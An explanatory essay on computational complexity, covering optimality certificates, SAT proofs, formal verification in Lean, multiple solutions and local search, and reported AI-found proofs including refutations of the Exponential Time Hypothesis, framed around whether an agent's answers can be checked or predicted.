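The general version works in the same way. Suppose the problem is to maximize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where c, x and b are lists of numbers and A is a table of them. Any list u of non-negative multipliers with Aᵀu ≥ c gives a bound, because c·x ≤ u·Ax ≤ u·b. Finding the multipliers with the lowest bound is itself a linear programme, called the *dual*. The duality theorem guarantees that whenever the original problem has a best value, the best multipliers give a bound exactly equal to it. Every optimal answer to a linear programme therefore has a short certificate. (Polynomial-time methods for solving linear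 programmes also exist, so a predictor could find the best value herself.)

A proof that an answer is optimal can be quick to check even when there is no known fast way to find the answer. Suppose the agent's goal is to find the smallest factor, other than 1, of a 600-digit number. If the agent gives the complete list of prime factors, the predictor can check that each is prime and that their product is the original number, then pick the smallest. Any other factor is a product of primes on the list, so it can't be smaller. But finding the list means factoring the number, and there is no known fast method for that.

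### When the variables must be whole numbers

The certificate gets longer when fractions are not allowed. Suppose that the water and pasta come in one-tonne pallets and that the van has only 5 cubic metres of space. The same multipliers now give a bound of 20 × 4 + 10 × 5 = £130, which a load with half a pallet of pasta would reach. The best load of whole pallets is 4 of water, which earns £120. To prove that, the colleague has to split the problem into two cases. With no pasta, the weight limit allows at most £120. With at least one pallet of pasta, she multiplies the volume limit by 30 to get 30x + 90y ≤ 150, so the firm earns at most 150 − 40y, which is no more than £110.

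Finding the shortest travelling-salesman tour is also a whole-number problem. Each road has a variable that is 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if not. The variables for the roads at each city must add up to 2, since the tour arrives once and leaves once. If the variables may also take values between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear programme, and its multipliers give a lower bound on the length of every tour. Adding inequalities that all tours obey can raise the bound. One family of these inequalities says that a tour must cross the boundary of any group of cities at least twice. In 1954, George Dantzig and two colleagues found enough such inequalities for 49 cities in the United States to make the bound equal the length of their tour. This proved that their tour was the shortest possible, and the proof is short enough to check by hand.

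For the Sweden problem, the inequalities brought the bound to 855,391 in about three days of processor time. Most of the remaining work went into splitting the problem into cases, as with the pallets. According to the University of Waterloo, the last of five runs used a tree of 167,263 subproblems.

In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) turned a proof of this kind into a file that others can check. The instance comes from chip design, and solving it had taken more than 136 years of processor time. The 32-megabyte file holds the tour, the inequalities, the tree of cases and a set of multipliers for each case. Their checking program took about 569 hours (24 days) on one machine, roughly 2,000 times less than the solving.

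Verifying the lower bounds for all the cases took 70 seconds. The program spent nearly all the remaining time on 826 inequalities that matched no known type. For each one, it had to solve a small travelling-salesman problem to confirm that the inequality holds for every tour. Confirming that the tour is no longer than a given limit would have needed only 85,900 additions.

A reduction as large as this factor of 2,000 is not guaranteed on other maps. The tree of cases can grow exponentially with the number of cities, and no known type of certificate stays short for every map.

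### A colouring that stops at 7,825

Confirming that a problem has no solution can take a lot of computation, even when nothing needs optimizing. One example is the problem of colouring each whole number from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that such a colouring exists for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825.

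The problem translates into 3-SAT. Each number gets a variable that is true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two conditions. "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" rules out coloring all three blue, and "not-x₃ or not-x₄ or not-x₅" rules out coloring all three red. For the numbers up to 7,825, there are 6,494 variables and 18,944 conditions.

A computer can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a second. For 7,825, the three researchers split the problem into a million cases and worked through them all, using about 35,000 hours of processor time (two days on 800 cores). They then needed a proof that none of the cases had a solution.

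Such a proof is a list of new conditions, each of which follows from earlier ones, and it ends in a contradiction. For example, "x or y" and "not-x or y" together imply that y is true, while "x or not-y" and "not-x or not-y" imply that y is false, so no assignment meets all four conditions. Each step is quick to check, but there can be a very large number of steps. The full proof for 7,825 came to almost 200 terabytes and took another 16,000 hours to check. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte compressed version, from which a computer can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours.

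A much shorter argument still depends on a claim about every valid colouring up to 7,824, which is just as laborious to establish. Once the colour of one number is fixed, to rule out simply swapping red and blue, all of these colourings make 5,180 and 5,865 the same colour and make 625 and 7,800 the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², neither colour is left for 7,825. Heule and colleagues leave open whether there is a proof that a person could read.

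Checking an answer can even take more processor time than finding it. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) rebuilt the proof in 508 days of processor time. Converting it into the format for their checker, which they had proved correct, took 871 days, and the check took 2,608. They also say that formulas without solutions are unlikely to have short certificates in the worst case, because if they did, NP and coNP would be the same class.

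### Why a chess move is harder still

A shorter tour is enough to show that a tour isn't the shortest, but there may be no short proof that a chess move is bad. A move wins for White if White has a good answer to every reply Black can make, turn after turn, until checkmate. Proving this takes a complete plan of White's answers. If Black has 30 possible replies each time, a plan for ten turns covers 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, lines of play. Many of them lead to the same positions, so a table of positions can replace the list of lines, but no known method keeps that table short as the board grows. Proving that a move does not win takes a plan for Black, which can be just as long.

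Ordinary chess has a fixed board and so a finite number of positions, so the theory doesn't apply to it. It does apply to *generalized chess*, played on n-by-n boards with correspondingly more pieces. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no polynomial-time method can tell who wins from every position in generalized chess, whereas the difficulty of 3-SAT is still a conjecture. Their proof translates every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time into chess positions, and by the time hierarchy theorem some of those problems have no polynomial-time method.

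Nobody has proved that short certificates for winning moves are impossible. But if every winning position had one that a computer could check quickly, NP would contain every problem solvable in exponential time, which hardly anyone expects. So an observer of Deep Blue can confirm a checkmate by looking at the board, but has no quick way to confirm that the twentieth move was the best one available.

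### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is easy to check if it is written in a formal language. Otherwise, referees can spend years on a long one. In Lean, a widely used formal language, people or programs write definitions, a theorem and its proof, and a computer checks every step. "Prove this statement" is then a satisfying goal, because any proof that passes will do.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The open problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, was whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of AI agents, with about 10,000 running at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another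 model then took 17 hours to write the argument in Lean and verify it.

The 17 hours include translating the proof into Lean, which nobody has to repeat. Anyone can now run the finished file through Lean, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Translation used to be the obstacle. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (John D. Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 estimate that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week.

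The case also shows that knowing a goal may help little in predicting the answer. The prize rules list four statements, two saying that the motion stays smooth and two saying that it can break down. OpenAI set separate groups of agents to work on each side. So the people who chose the goal could have checked a proof of any of the four statements, but they didn't know in advance whether the answer would be smoothness or breakdown.

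Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A small slip can change that meaning completely. For example, subtraction of whole numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 143 − 150 is 0. If someone writes "length − 150 = 0" to say that a route is exactly 150 kilometres long, every shorter route also meets the condition. Lean would still accept a correct proof of the statement.

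*Beyond Compilation* (2026), a benchmark for programs that translate mathematics into Lean, separately tests whether Lean accepts the translated statement and whether that statement makes the same claim as the original. There is no answer key for the translations, since one claim can have several faithful translations. The originals can also be faulty. Of the benchmark's 227 textbook statements, 18 were either false as written or had lost some of their context when the researchers extracted them.

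The computer scientist Bill Gasarch takes the same view of the recent AI proofs in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). He is concerned that Lean might be verifying a different theorem from the one people meant, not that Lean has bugs. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that Anthropic attached a similar warning to its own Lean proof of a claimed result about algebraic complexity. In OpenAI's case, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI says that its result establishes two of the four official statements, while The Next Web treats whether it meets the prize's terms as an open question for mathematicians. Either way, someone has to compare the definitions with the official wording.

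A Lean proof can also be correct while the ordinary-language proof published beside it is wrong, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues. Mathematicians want to understand a proof's ideas as well as know that the theorem is true, and few of them will read millions of lines of Lean to find those ideas.

Reading a statement is still far less work than reading its proof, and this is also true of the older examples. The program that turns the colouring problem into a formula has 19 lines, which a person can inspect in a few minutes, while a machine checks the 200-terabyte proof. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that their result confirms the theorem provided that the formula correctly describes the problem.

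### What the colleague can confirm

For a satisfying goal with a fast checker, the colleague can quickly confirm the planner's answer, however long the planner took to find it. For an optimizing goal, she can do the same if the answer comes with a short certificate, such as the two multipliers for the van's load. She may have to ask for the certificate, and the planner is the right person to ask because the cases and bounds that make it up are often by-products of the search. Eurasia Review recommends that buyers of routing software insist on getting any such bound with the route.

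Without a certificate, she can still confirm that the route visits every address and measure its length. She can also look for a shorter route herself, and finding one would prove the planner wrong. Failing to find one is some evidence that the planner is right, and the better she searched, the stronger that evidence is.

A lower bound also helps someone predict the length of the agent's answer before it arrives. In June 2003, anyone who knew Helsgaun's tour and the current bound could have said that an agent that always returns the shortest tour of Sweden would return one between 855,528 and 855,597 units long. That range fixes the length to within a hundredth of one percent, but it doesn't determine which town comes after Stockholm.

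## If several solutions would do, which one will the agent give?

The shortest tour of Sweden doesn't determine which town comes after Stockholm, because a driver can take the tour in either direction. The van's route can also be reversed, and if the distances are the same both ways, the reverse is just as short. So the colleague could find the shortest route herself and still have an even chance of naming the wrong first address.

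Finding a route that meets the firm's goal is therefore different from predicting which route this planner will hand in. The colleague may also want to know later whether the planner or somebody else chose a given route. The checker doesn't help with predicting the planner's route or identifying who chose a route, because every suitable route passes it.

### Eight solutions and three bits

Take just the last four conditions of the seven-condition formula:

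- w or not-y or z
- not-w or x or y
- not-w or not-x or z
- not-w or not-y or not-z

This shorter formula has eight solutions. In six of them, w is false, x can have either value, and y and z can have any values except y true with z false. In the other two, w is true, and either x and z are true and y is false, or x and z are false and y is true.

Suppose a predictor has worked out all eight solutions but knows nothing about the agent's habits. She has no reason to prefer one to another, so she gives each a probability of 1/8. If she has to name one, she will usually be wrong, even though she has done more searching than the agent, which needed only one solution.

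A common score for forecasts is the *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. Here the loss is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. She gets the same total if she forecasts one variable at a time. Suppose the agent makes all four variables false. Six of the eight solutions have w false, so her loss on w is log₂(8/6), or 0.415 bits. Half of those six have x false, which adds 1 bit. Two of the remaining three have y false, which adds 0.585 bits, and one of those two has z false, which adds 1 bit, for a total of 3.

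Two agents with the same goal can give different answers. One that tries assignments in dictionary order, with false before true, returns its first assignment, which makes every variable false. Another that tries true before false rejects two assignments and then returns the one with w, x and z true and y false. Both agents are competent, and the checker accepts both answers. If the predictor knows that the agent is one of these two, she can tell which from its answer to this formula.

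So the 3 bits measure her ignorance of the agent's habits, and she can reduce them by watching it work. But if the agent picks its solution by rolling an eight-sided die, nobody can be right more than one time in eight without seeing the die, even with a copy of the agent's program. She also can't guarantee doing better than 3 bits if she knows only the goal. However she divides her probabilities among the eight solutions, at least one gets 1/8 or less, and there is a competent agent that always gives that one.

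Large formulas can have far more solutions. Suppose we choose 1,275 three-part conditions at random on 300 variables. Each condition rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so the average number of solutions is 2^300 × (7/8)^1275, or about 2^54. A few formulas with very many solutions raise this average, and some formulas have none. If a formula has 2^54 solutions and we know nothing about the agent's habits, our log loss is 54 bits.

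Extra solutions make it easier to find one. In *The Complexity of Unique k-SAT*, Calabro, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2006) analyse a simple method that sets the variables one at a time in random order. If a condition can now be made true only by the current variable, the method sets the variable to make it true. Otherwise it tosses a coin. For three-part conditions, they show that one run on a problem with n variables and s solutions finds a solution with probability at least (s/2^n)^(2/3). Going from one solution to eight raises this minimum probability by a factor of 4, but it cuts the chance that a solution picked at random matches the agent's from 1 to 1/8.

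### Would a single solution make prediction easy?

If a formula has only one solution, every competent agent gives it. The predictor might also hope that such formulas are easier to solve, since the agent doesn't have to choose between answers.

Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, showed that this hope is almost certainly false. They gave a way to turn any formula that has solutions into one that, with a reasonable chance, has exactly one. The method adds random *parity conditions* to the formula. To make each condition, we toss a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it in a group, then toss once more to decide whether the number of true variables in the group must be even or odd.

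Suppose the first group drawn for the eight-solution formula is w and x, and an even number of them must be true. Four solutions remain, three with w and x both false and one with both true. If the next condition is that an odd number of x and z are true, two remain. If the third is that an even number of y and z are true, only the solution with w and x false and y and z true remains. It still satisfies the original formula, because the added conditions only remove solutions.

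Lucky draws like that one are common. A given solution passes a random parity condition with probability 1/2, because the last toss decides whether the condition requires even or odd. Two different solutions both pass with probability 1/4, because they differ in some variable, and the toss that decides whether this variable is in the group also determines whether the two have the same parity.

With four random conditions, each of the eight solutions therefore survives with probability 1/16, and any two both survive with probability 1/256. The chance that a particular solution is the only survivor is at least 1/16 − 7/256 = 9/256. Adding this up over the eight solutions, the chance that exactly one survives is at least 72/256, or about 28%.

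In general, the chance of leaving exactly one solution is at least 3/16 if the number of conditions is between one and two more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of solutions. We don't usually know the number of solutions, but for 300 variables we can try every number of conditions from 2 to 301, which gives 300 formulas. Each round of 300 has at least a 3/16 chance of including a formula with a single solution, and the chance that 23 rounds all fail is less than 1%.

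Suppose someone had a fast method that works only on formulas with a single solution. We could run it on all 6,900 formulas from the 23 rounds, stop it whenever it takes too long, and use the checker to discard wrong outputs. If the original formula has a solution, this would find one at least 99% of the time. So a fast method for single-solution formulas would give a fast randomized method for every problem in NP. Valiant and Vazirani point out that their result strengthens the belief that some problems have unique solutions that are hard to find. Whether such problems exist is a central question in cryptography.

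The theorem doesn't show that single-solution formulas are as hard as the others. As Calabro and colleagues explain, writing the parity conditions as three-part conditions roughly squares the number of variables. A condition on 150 variables needs about 150 helper variables to keep a running tally, so 300 such conditions need about 45,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method for single-solution formulas whose running time grows like 2^√n, even if the general problem needs time exponential in n. Calabro and colleagues narrow this gap by using parity conditions on only a few variables each. They show that the best exponential growth rates for single-solution formulas and for all formulas approach the same limit as the conditions in the formulas get longer.

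The method also depends on random numbers. In *NP Might Not Be As Easy As Detecting Unique Solutions*, Beigel, Buhrman and Fortnow constructed an oracle with which formulas with at most one solution are easy but P and NP differ, so an argument that works with every oracle needs the randomness. If we guess the number of conditions instead of trying every number, one attempt succeeds with probability proportional to 1/n. In *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, Dell, Kabanets and colleagues show that a natural class of methods can't do better.

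### A rule for choosing one solution

Agents could also avoid the ambiguity by all following the same convention, such as giving the first solution in dictionary order. The goal would then determine the answer. But to confirm that a solution is the first, the predictor needs to know that no earlier assignment works. Like the claim that no route is shorter, this may have no short certificate.

A cleverer convention might pick exactly one solution for every formula that has any, along with a short certificate that lets a checker confirm the choice. No other solution would have such a certificate.

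Hemaspaandra, Naik, Ogihara and Selman proved in 1996 that if a convention like this exists, the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP. Each later class contains the problems that would be in NP if the checker could instantly solve any problem in the class below. A typical problem one level above NP is whether we can choose w and x so that a formula is true whatever y and z are. The hierarchy collapses if all the classes from some level up are the same. Most researchers doubt that it does, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Assuming that it doesn't collapse is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because if P equals NP, every class in the hierarchy equals P.

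Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2006) explain the proof in *The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions*. It needs only a convention for problems with at most two answers. The problem here is to name one of two given formulas that has a solution. If both have solutions, either answer is correct, and the convention picks one and supplies a certificate. We can think of this as a match that the chosen formula wins.

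Suppose every formula of a given length that has a solution plays all the others. Some formula must lose to at least half of its opponents. We put it on a list, remove it and every formula that beat it, and repeat with the rest until none are left. If we start with 1,000 formulas, the list has at most nine, and every formula not on the list beats at least one that is.

A formula without a solution loses to everything on the list, because the convention has to name a formula that has one. So if a formula isn't on the list, the certificates from its nine matches prove that it has no solution. One short list for each length would thus be enough to give every unsolvable formula a short certificate, and this in turn would make the hierarchy collapse. (The full proof must also guard against a wrong list, which it does by using a longer one.)

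The theorem limits what the predictor can confirm even after the agent has answered. Suppose an agent uses no random numbers and solves every formula that has a solution. If each of its answers had a short proof that its program gives that answer and no other, the agent's choices would form a convention with certificates, and the hierarchy would collapse. So unless the hierarchy collapses, some of the agent's answers have no short proof that they are the agent's choice, whatever method it uses.

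In practice, the planner can sign each route with a secret digital key, and the colleague can quickly confirm that the route came from someone who has the key. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because in the usual schemes every possible route, including those the planner didn't choose, has a valid signature, though it is very hard to find without the key.

### Any local optimum, or this one?

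In all these examples, finding any solution may be hard. Sometimes it is easy to find one but hard to predict which one a particular method will produce.

Many practical route planners use *local search*. They start with some route and replace two of its legs with two others whenever that makes it shorter. A route is a *local optimum* when no such change would shorten it. For the van's 21 stops, including the depot, there are only 189 ways to change two legs of a route, so checking that a route is a local optimum takes almost no time. Which local optimum the planner reaches depends on the starting route and on the *pivoting rule*, the rule for choosing among several possible improvements.

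*How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) gives a simple example where predicting the result is hard. An agent reads each assignment as a binary number, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and tries to minimize a score. The score is 0 if the assignment solves the formula, and otherwise it is the assignment's number. The agent starts with every variable true and can only subtract one at a time, so it counts down until it reaches a solution or zero. On the seven-condition formula, it starts at 15 and stops at 10, the solution with w and y true and x and z false.

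Zero is always a local optimum because there is nothing below it, so anyone can name a local optimum without any work. But if the all-false assignment doesn't satisfy the formula, this agent ends at zero exactly when the formula has no solution. Predicting where it stops is therefore NP-hard.

The same paper proves that finding *some* local optimum can't be NP-hard for any problem of this kind unless NP = coNP. It also proves that it is NP-hard to predict the result of the Kernighan–Lin method, which people use for splitting a network into two equal halves with as little weight as possible on the links between them.

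Later results are stronger. The Max-Cut problem is to split the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have as much total weight as possible. Local search for this problem moves one point at a time. In *The Complexity of Local Max-Cut*, Tscheuschner (2012) reports that Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that predicting the result of this search is PSPACE-complete. *PSPACE* is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. A problem in PSPACE is *PSPACE-complete* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Tscheuschner shows that prediction stays PSPACE-complete even if no point has more than four links.

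Ganian, Hoang and colleagues point out in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* that each of these results applies to one combination of problem and pivoting rule. The results also rely on links with very different weights. If every link has weight 1, each move increases the number of links between the groups by at least one, so the search makes at most as many moves as there are links. A predictor who knows the starting split and the rule can then simply run the search.

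But if she doesn't know the rule, even these unweighted problems are hard for her. Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025) prove in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* that finding two local optima is NP-hard for unweighted Max-Cut and several other problems where finding one is easy. So she can quickly find one answer the agent might give, but no known fast method always finds a second, let alone all the answers she would need to spread her probabilities over.

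### Which optimum will the simplex method reach?

The contrast is sharpest in linear programming, where polynomial-time methods find an optimal answer. Suppose the van's limits are still 4 tonnes and 6 cubic metres, but a tonne of water now earns £20 and a tonne of pasta £60. Two tonnes of pasta earn £120, and so do 3 tonnes of water with 1 of pasta. No load earns more, because multiplying the volume limit by 20 gives 20x + 60y ≤ 120. This certificate proves that both loads are optimal, so the colleague can't use it to predict which one the planner will choose.

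The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, is a form of local search. It starts at a corner of the region of allowed loads and moves along the edges to better corners until it can find none. Dantzig's pivoting rule increases the quantity with the highest gain per unit. Starting with an empty van, it adds pasta, reaches 2 tonnes and stops. Robert Bland's rule, also well known, increases the first quantity on the list that would help. If water comes first, the method goes to 4 tonnes of water, which earns £80, and then to 3 tonnes of water and 1 of pasta.

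With two goods, anyone can follow these steps by hand. For linear programmes in general, Fearnley and Savani (2014) prove in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* that finding the optimum that Dantzig's rule reaches is PSPACE-complete. They build linear programmes whose simplex steps imitate a computer circuit. Part of the construction works as a clock. At each tick, one copy of the circuit computes a new result while a second copies it as the next input, and then the two swap roles. The number of ticks grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, and the optimum that the method finally reaches depends on the last result.

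A predictor can quickly find an optimal answer, but if P and PSPACE differ, no polynomial-time method always predicts which optimal answer this agent will give. By the earlier theorem, a perfect predictor needs at least the search time, but here she needs far more.

If a linear programme has only one optimum, you can easily predict the answer, because any fast method finds it. Fearnley and Savani show that the agent's route to that answer can still be hard to predict. It is PSPACE-complete to tell whether the simplex method with Dantzig's rule will ever bring a given variable into the basis, and this doesn't depend on the programme having several optima.

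In *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory*, Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2014) constructed a pivoting rule for which it is PSPACE-complete to tell whether the simplex method will pass through a given corner. They acknowledge that the rule is artificial, but they conjectured that the same holds for most of the familiar rules.

They also found an exception, the shadow-vertex rule. This rule starts with an altered version of the problem, for which the starting corner is already optimal, and gradually changes that version into the real problem. It moves to a new corner whenever the current one stops being optimal, so a corner is on the path exactly when it is optimal at some stage of the change. A predictor can test this quickly for any given corner by solving a short list of inequalities with one unknown, even on programmes where the path is exponentially long.

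According to Adler and colleagues, this predictability also helped explain why the simplex method is usually fast. In the early 1980s, researchers struggled to calculate its average running time because they couldn't tell which corners it would visit. They made progress when Karl Heinz Borgwardt and Stephen Smale thought of studying the shadow-vertex rule.

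## Does the argument depend on P being different from NP?

A perfect predictor of a competent agent needs at least as much time as the fastest solver, and the proof of this assumes nothing about P and NP. Whether P equals NP affects only how high this lower limit is. If they are equal, the fastest solver may be very fast, so the limit may be low.

### What a proof of P ≠ NP would establish

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no polynomial-time method solves every instance of 3-SAT or of any other NP-hard problem. For any polynomial time limit, a method that always answers 3-SAT correctly would exceed the limit on infinitely many formulas. If it exceeded the limit on only finitely many, we could store their answers in a table, and the method with its table would run in polynomial time.

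A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't tell us how hard any particular formula is, or formulas of any particular size. The hard formulas might all have more than a billion variables, or be so rare that nobody would ever meet one. The proof also wouldn't establish how long the hard ones take. A method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps for n variables isn't polynomial, because the exponent grows with n. But for 300 variables that is about 2 × 10^20 steps, which the machine from earlier, at a billion billion steps a second, would finish in about four minutes.

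Researchers are a long way from proving anything of this strength. They usually measure the difficulty of a problem at a fixed size by counting the logic gates in the smallest circuit that solves it. Proving P ≠ NP this way requires showing that some problem in NP needs more gates than any polynomial in n. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that for general circuits the known lower bounds on comparable problems were only proportional to n. In late 2026 Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a slightly higher bound, n times a power of log n, in an OpenAI preprint on another subject. It applies to the problem of deciding whether a list contains a repeated item, and it still needs independent confirmation.

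### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP leaves open a wide range of running times between polynomial and exponential. To narrow that range, complexity theorists adopted a stronger assumption, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) is that for some constant ε above zero, no method solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in a constant times 2^(εn) steps. If ε were 0.1, the worst-case time would grow by at least about 7% per added variable. ETH still allows solvers much faster than trying every assignment, and the best earlier methods already needed only about 1.3^n steps.

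Hundreds of papers rely on this hypothesis. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted it, in a preprint called *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic announced its own refutation hours later, in a paper that names Claude as its author. Both firms say their models found the core of the argument on 16 October.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the claimed running time of both methods as 2^(C × n × ln ln n / √(ln n)) for some constant C. If the number of conditions is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, OpenAI claims a slightly better 2^(C × n / √(ln n)). The divisor √(ln n) grows without limit, so each extra variable eventually increases the running time by less than any fixed percentage, which contradicts ETH. But the divisor grows extremely slowly, from about 2.4 at 300 variables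 to 10 at about 10^43.

### Counting solutions by turning a dial

Both methods count a formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has one. A fast way to count solutions would also give a fast way to find one, using the 301 yes-or-no questions described earlier.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's method with an example. The conditions are "x or y" and "y or z", and five of the eight ways to assign true or false to x, y and z satisfy both. We get this count by scoring each condition 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, multiplying the two scores, and adding up the products over all eight assignments. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, the score of "y or z" is 1 − (1 − y)(1 − z).

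Next we add a parameter T to the second condition only, replacing its y with (1 − T)y + Tz. If z is 1, that condition's score is still 1. If z is 0, its score is (1 − T)y. Three assignments with z true satisfy the first condition and contribute 1 each. Two assignments with z false and y true contribute 1 − T each, and the others contribute nothing. The total is 5 − 2T.

At T = 0 the total is the count we want, but the problem is hard there. At T = 1 the second condition involves only z, so the two conditions share no variables and we can count their solutions separately. The first has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in T and its slope at T = 1 is −2, so at T = 0 it must be 5.

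For a large formula, the total is a polynomial of much higher degree, so the method needs its value and several rates of change at multiple dial settings. A hard formula also never splits into completely independent groups of variables. The groups remain linked through summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the method has to try every combination of the summaries' values. Smaller groups need more summaries, and fewer dial settings need more rates of change. OpenAI's construction balances these requirements, and a second method in its appendix, which combines small tables of numbers along a network, gives sharper running times.

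So Fortnow's warning that a fast method could work in a strange way was a fair one.

### When would the new method pay off?

The running time contains a constant C, which OpenAI's preprint doesn't give. Dias and Lima work out, for various values of C, how large a formula must be before the general running time drops below 2^n, the time it takes to try every assignment. With C = 2 the formula needs about 10^32 variables, and with C = 3 it needs about 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

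"Checking versus finding" then traces the constants through OpenAI's proof. For random formulas with 4.26 conditions per variable, almost the same ratio as in the formula with 300 variables and 1,275 conditions, C comes to about 600,000. The time that the proof guarantees then stays above 2^n until the number of variables, written in binary, has more than 500 billion digits, and nobody could write down a formula that long.

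Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the other method. It shows, using only the main term of the running time, that a broad class of algorithms containing Anthropic's gives no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. By contrast, GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* reports a break-even point of 10 million variables. OpenAI's better formula would give roughly that figure with a constant of 4, but 10 million is far from 600,000.

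These are limits on what the proofs guarantee, and a cleverer version might do better. Majdoddin aimed to lower the break-even point. For now, though, a predictor with a 300-variable formula can do no better than she could before October.

### Checking the refutation

OpenAI and Anthropic both published Lean proofs. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's theorem gives a slightly weaker running time than the paper, but still refutes ETH. As with Navier–Stokes, people have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

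OpenAI gave that job to Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves, together with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, the three work without pay and signed no confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI agreed to their requests that it publish all its raw data and fund an academic conference. They wrote that taking part didn't mean they endorsed the claim, and they proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026. Williams told reporters that he would have preferred OpenAI to let a group of academics choose the reviewers.

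The reviewers do not appear to have published a verdict yet, but the evidence so far is good. Two competing firms report the same result, each with a machine-checked proof. According to Tamindir, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expects OpenAI's proof to hold up. Specialists have started to work as if the result is correct, and Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false.

In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Williams said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo was less cheerful, and said he wished a human had made the discovery and explained the thinking behind it. He expects almost no one outside his field to see immediate consequences.

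### What can replace the hypothesis?

Many lower bounds hold almost unchanged if a weaker assumption replaces ETH. Brunner and colleagues propose the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the statement that, for every constant ε above zero, no method solves 3-SAT in a constant times 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new methods don't break this limit, because ln ln n / √(ln n) shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of 1/n.

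Under ETH, no exact method can find the shortest tour through n points in a plane, with straight-line distances, in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no exact method can do so in 2^(n^(0.5−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The two limits are close, and both fit Concorde's median time, which seems to grow exponentially in √n.

The refutation also doesn't carry over to every problem in NP. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that it would speed up problems such as finding a large group of points in a network with no links between them, but finds no such speed-up for several problems whose solutions must be connected. One way to express connectedness with true-or-false variables is to record, for each point, a neighbour that leads back to a common starting point. Recording one of n points takes about log₂ n variables,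 so the formula has about n log₂ n of them. Substituting that number into the claimed running time gives an exponent that grows faster than n, so the speed-up disappears.

It also doesn't settle how hard satisfiability is when conditions can have any number of parts. Brunner and colleagues note that it is still possible that no method gets substantially below 2^n for such formulas.

### VP and VNP

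In November, by contrast, a proof showed that a problem is hard. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more products, over six billion of them for a 13 × 13 table. Some methods compute the determinant without going through them all, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no such shortcut exists for the permanent.

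In Valiant's terms, VP is a class of expressions that small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP is a class that contains VP and includes the permanent. The conjecture is that the two classes differ (VP ≠ VNP). This question resembles P versus NP, but it concerns arithmetic on symbols, which is easier to analyse than general computation.

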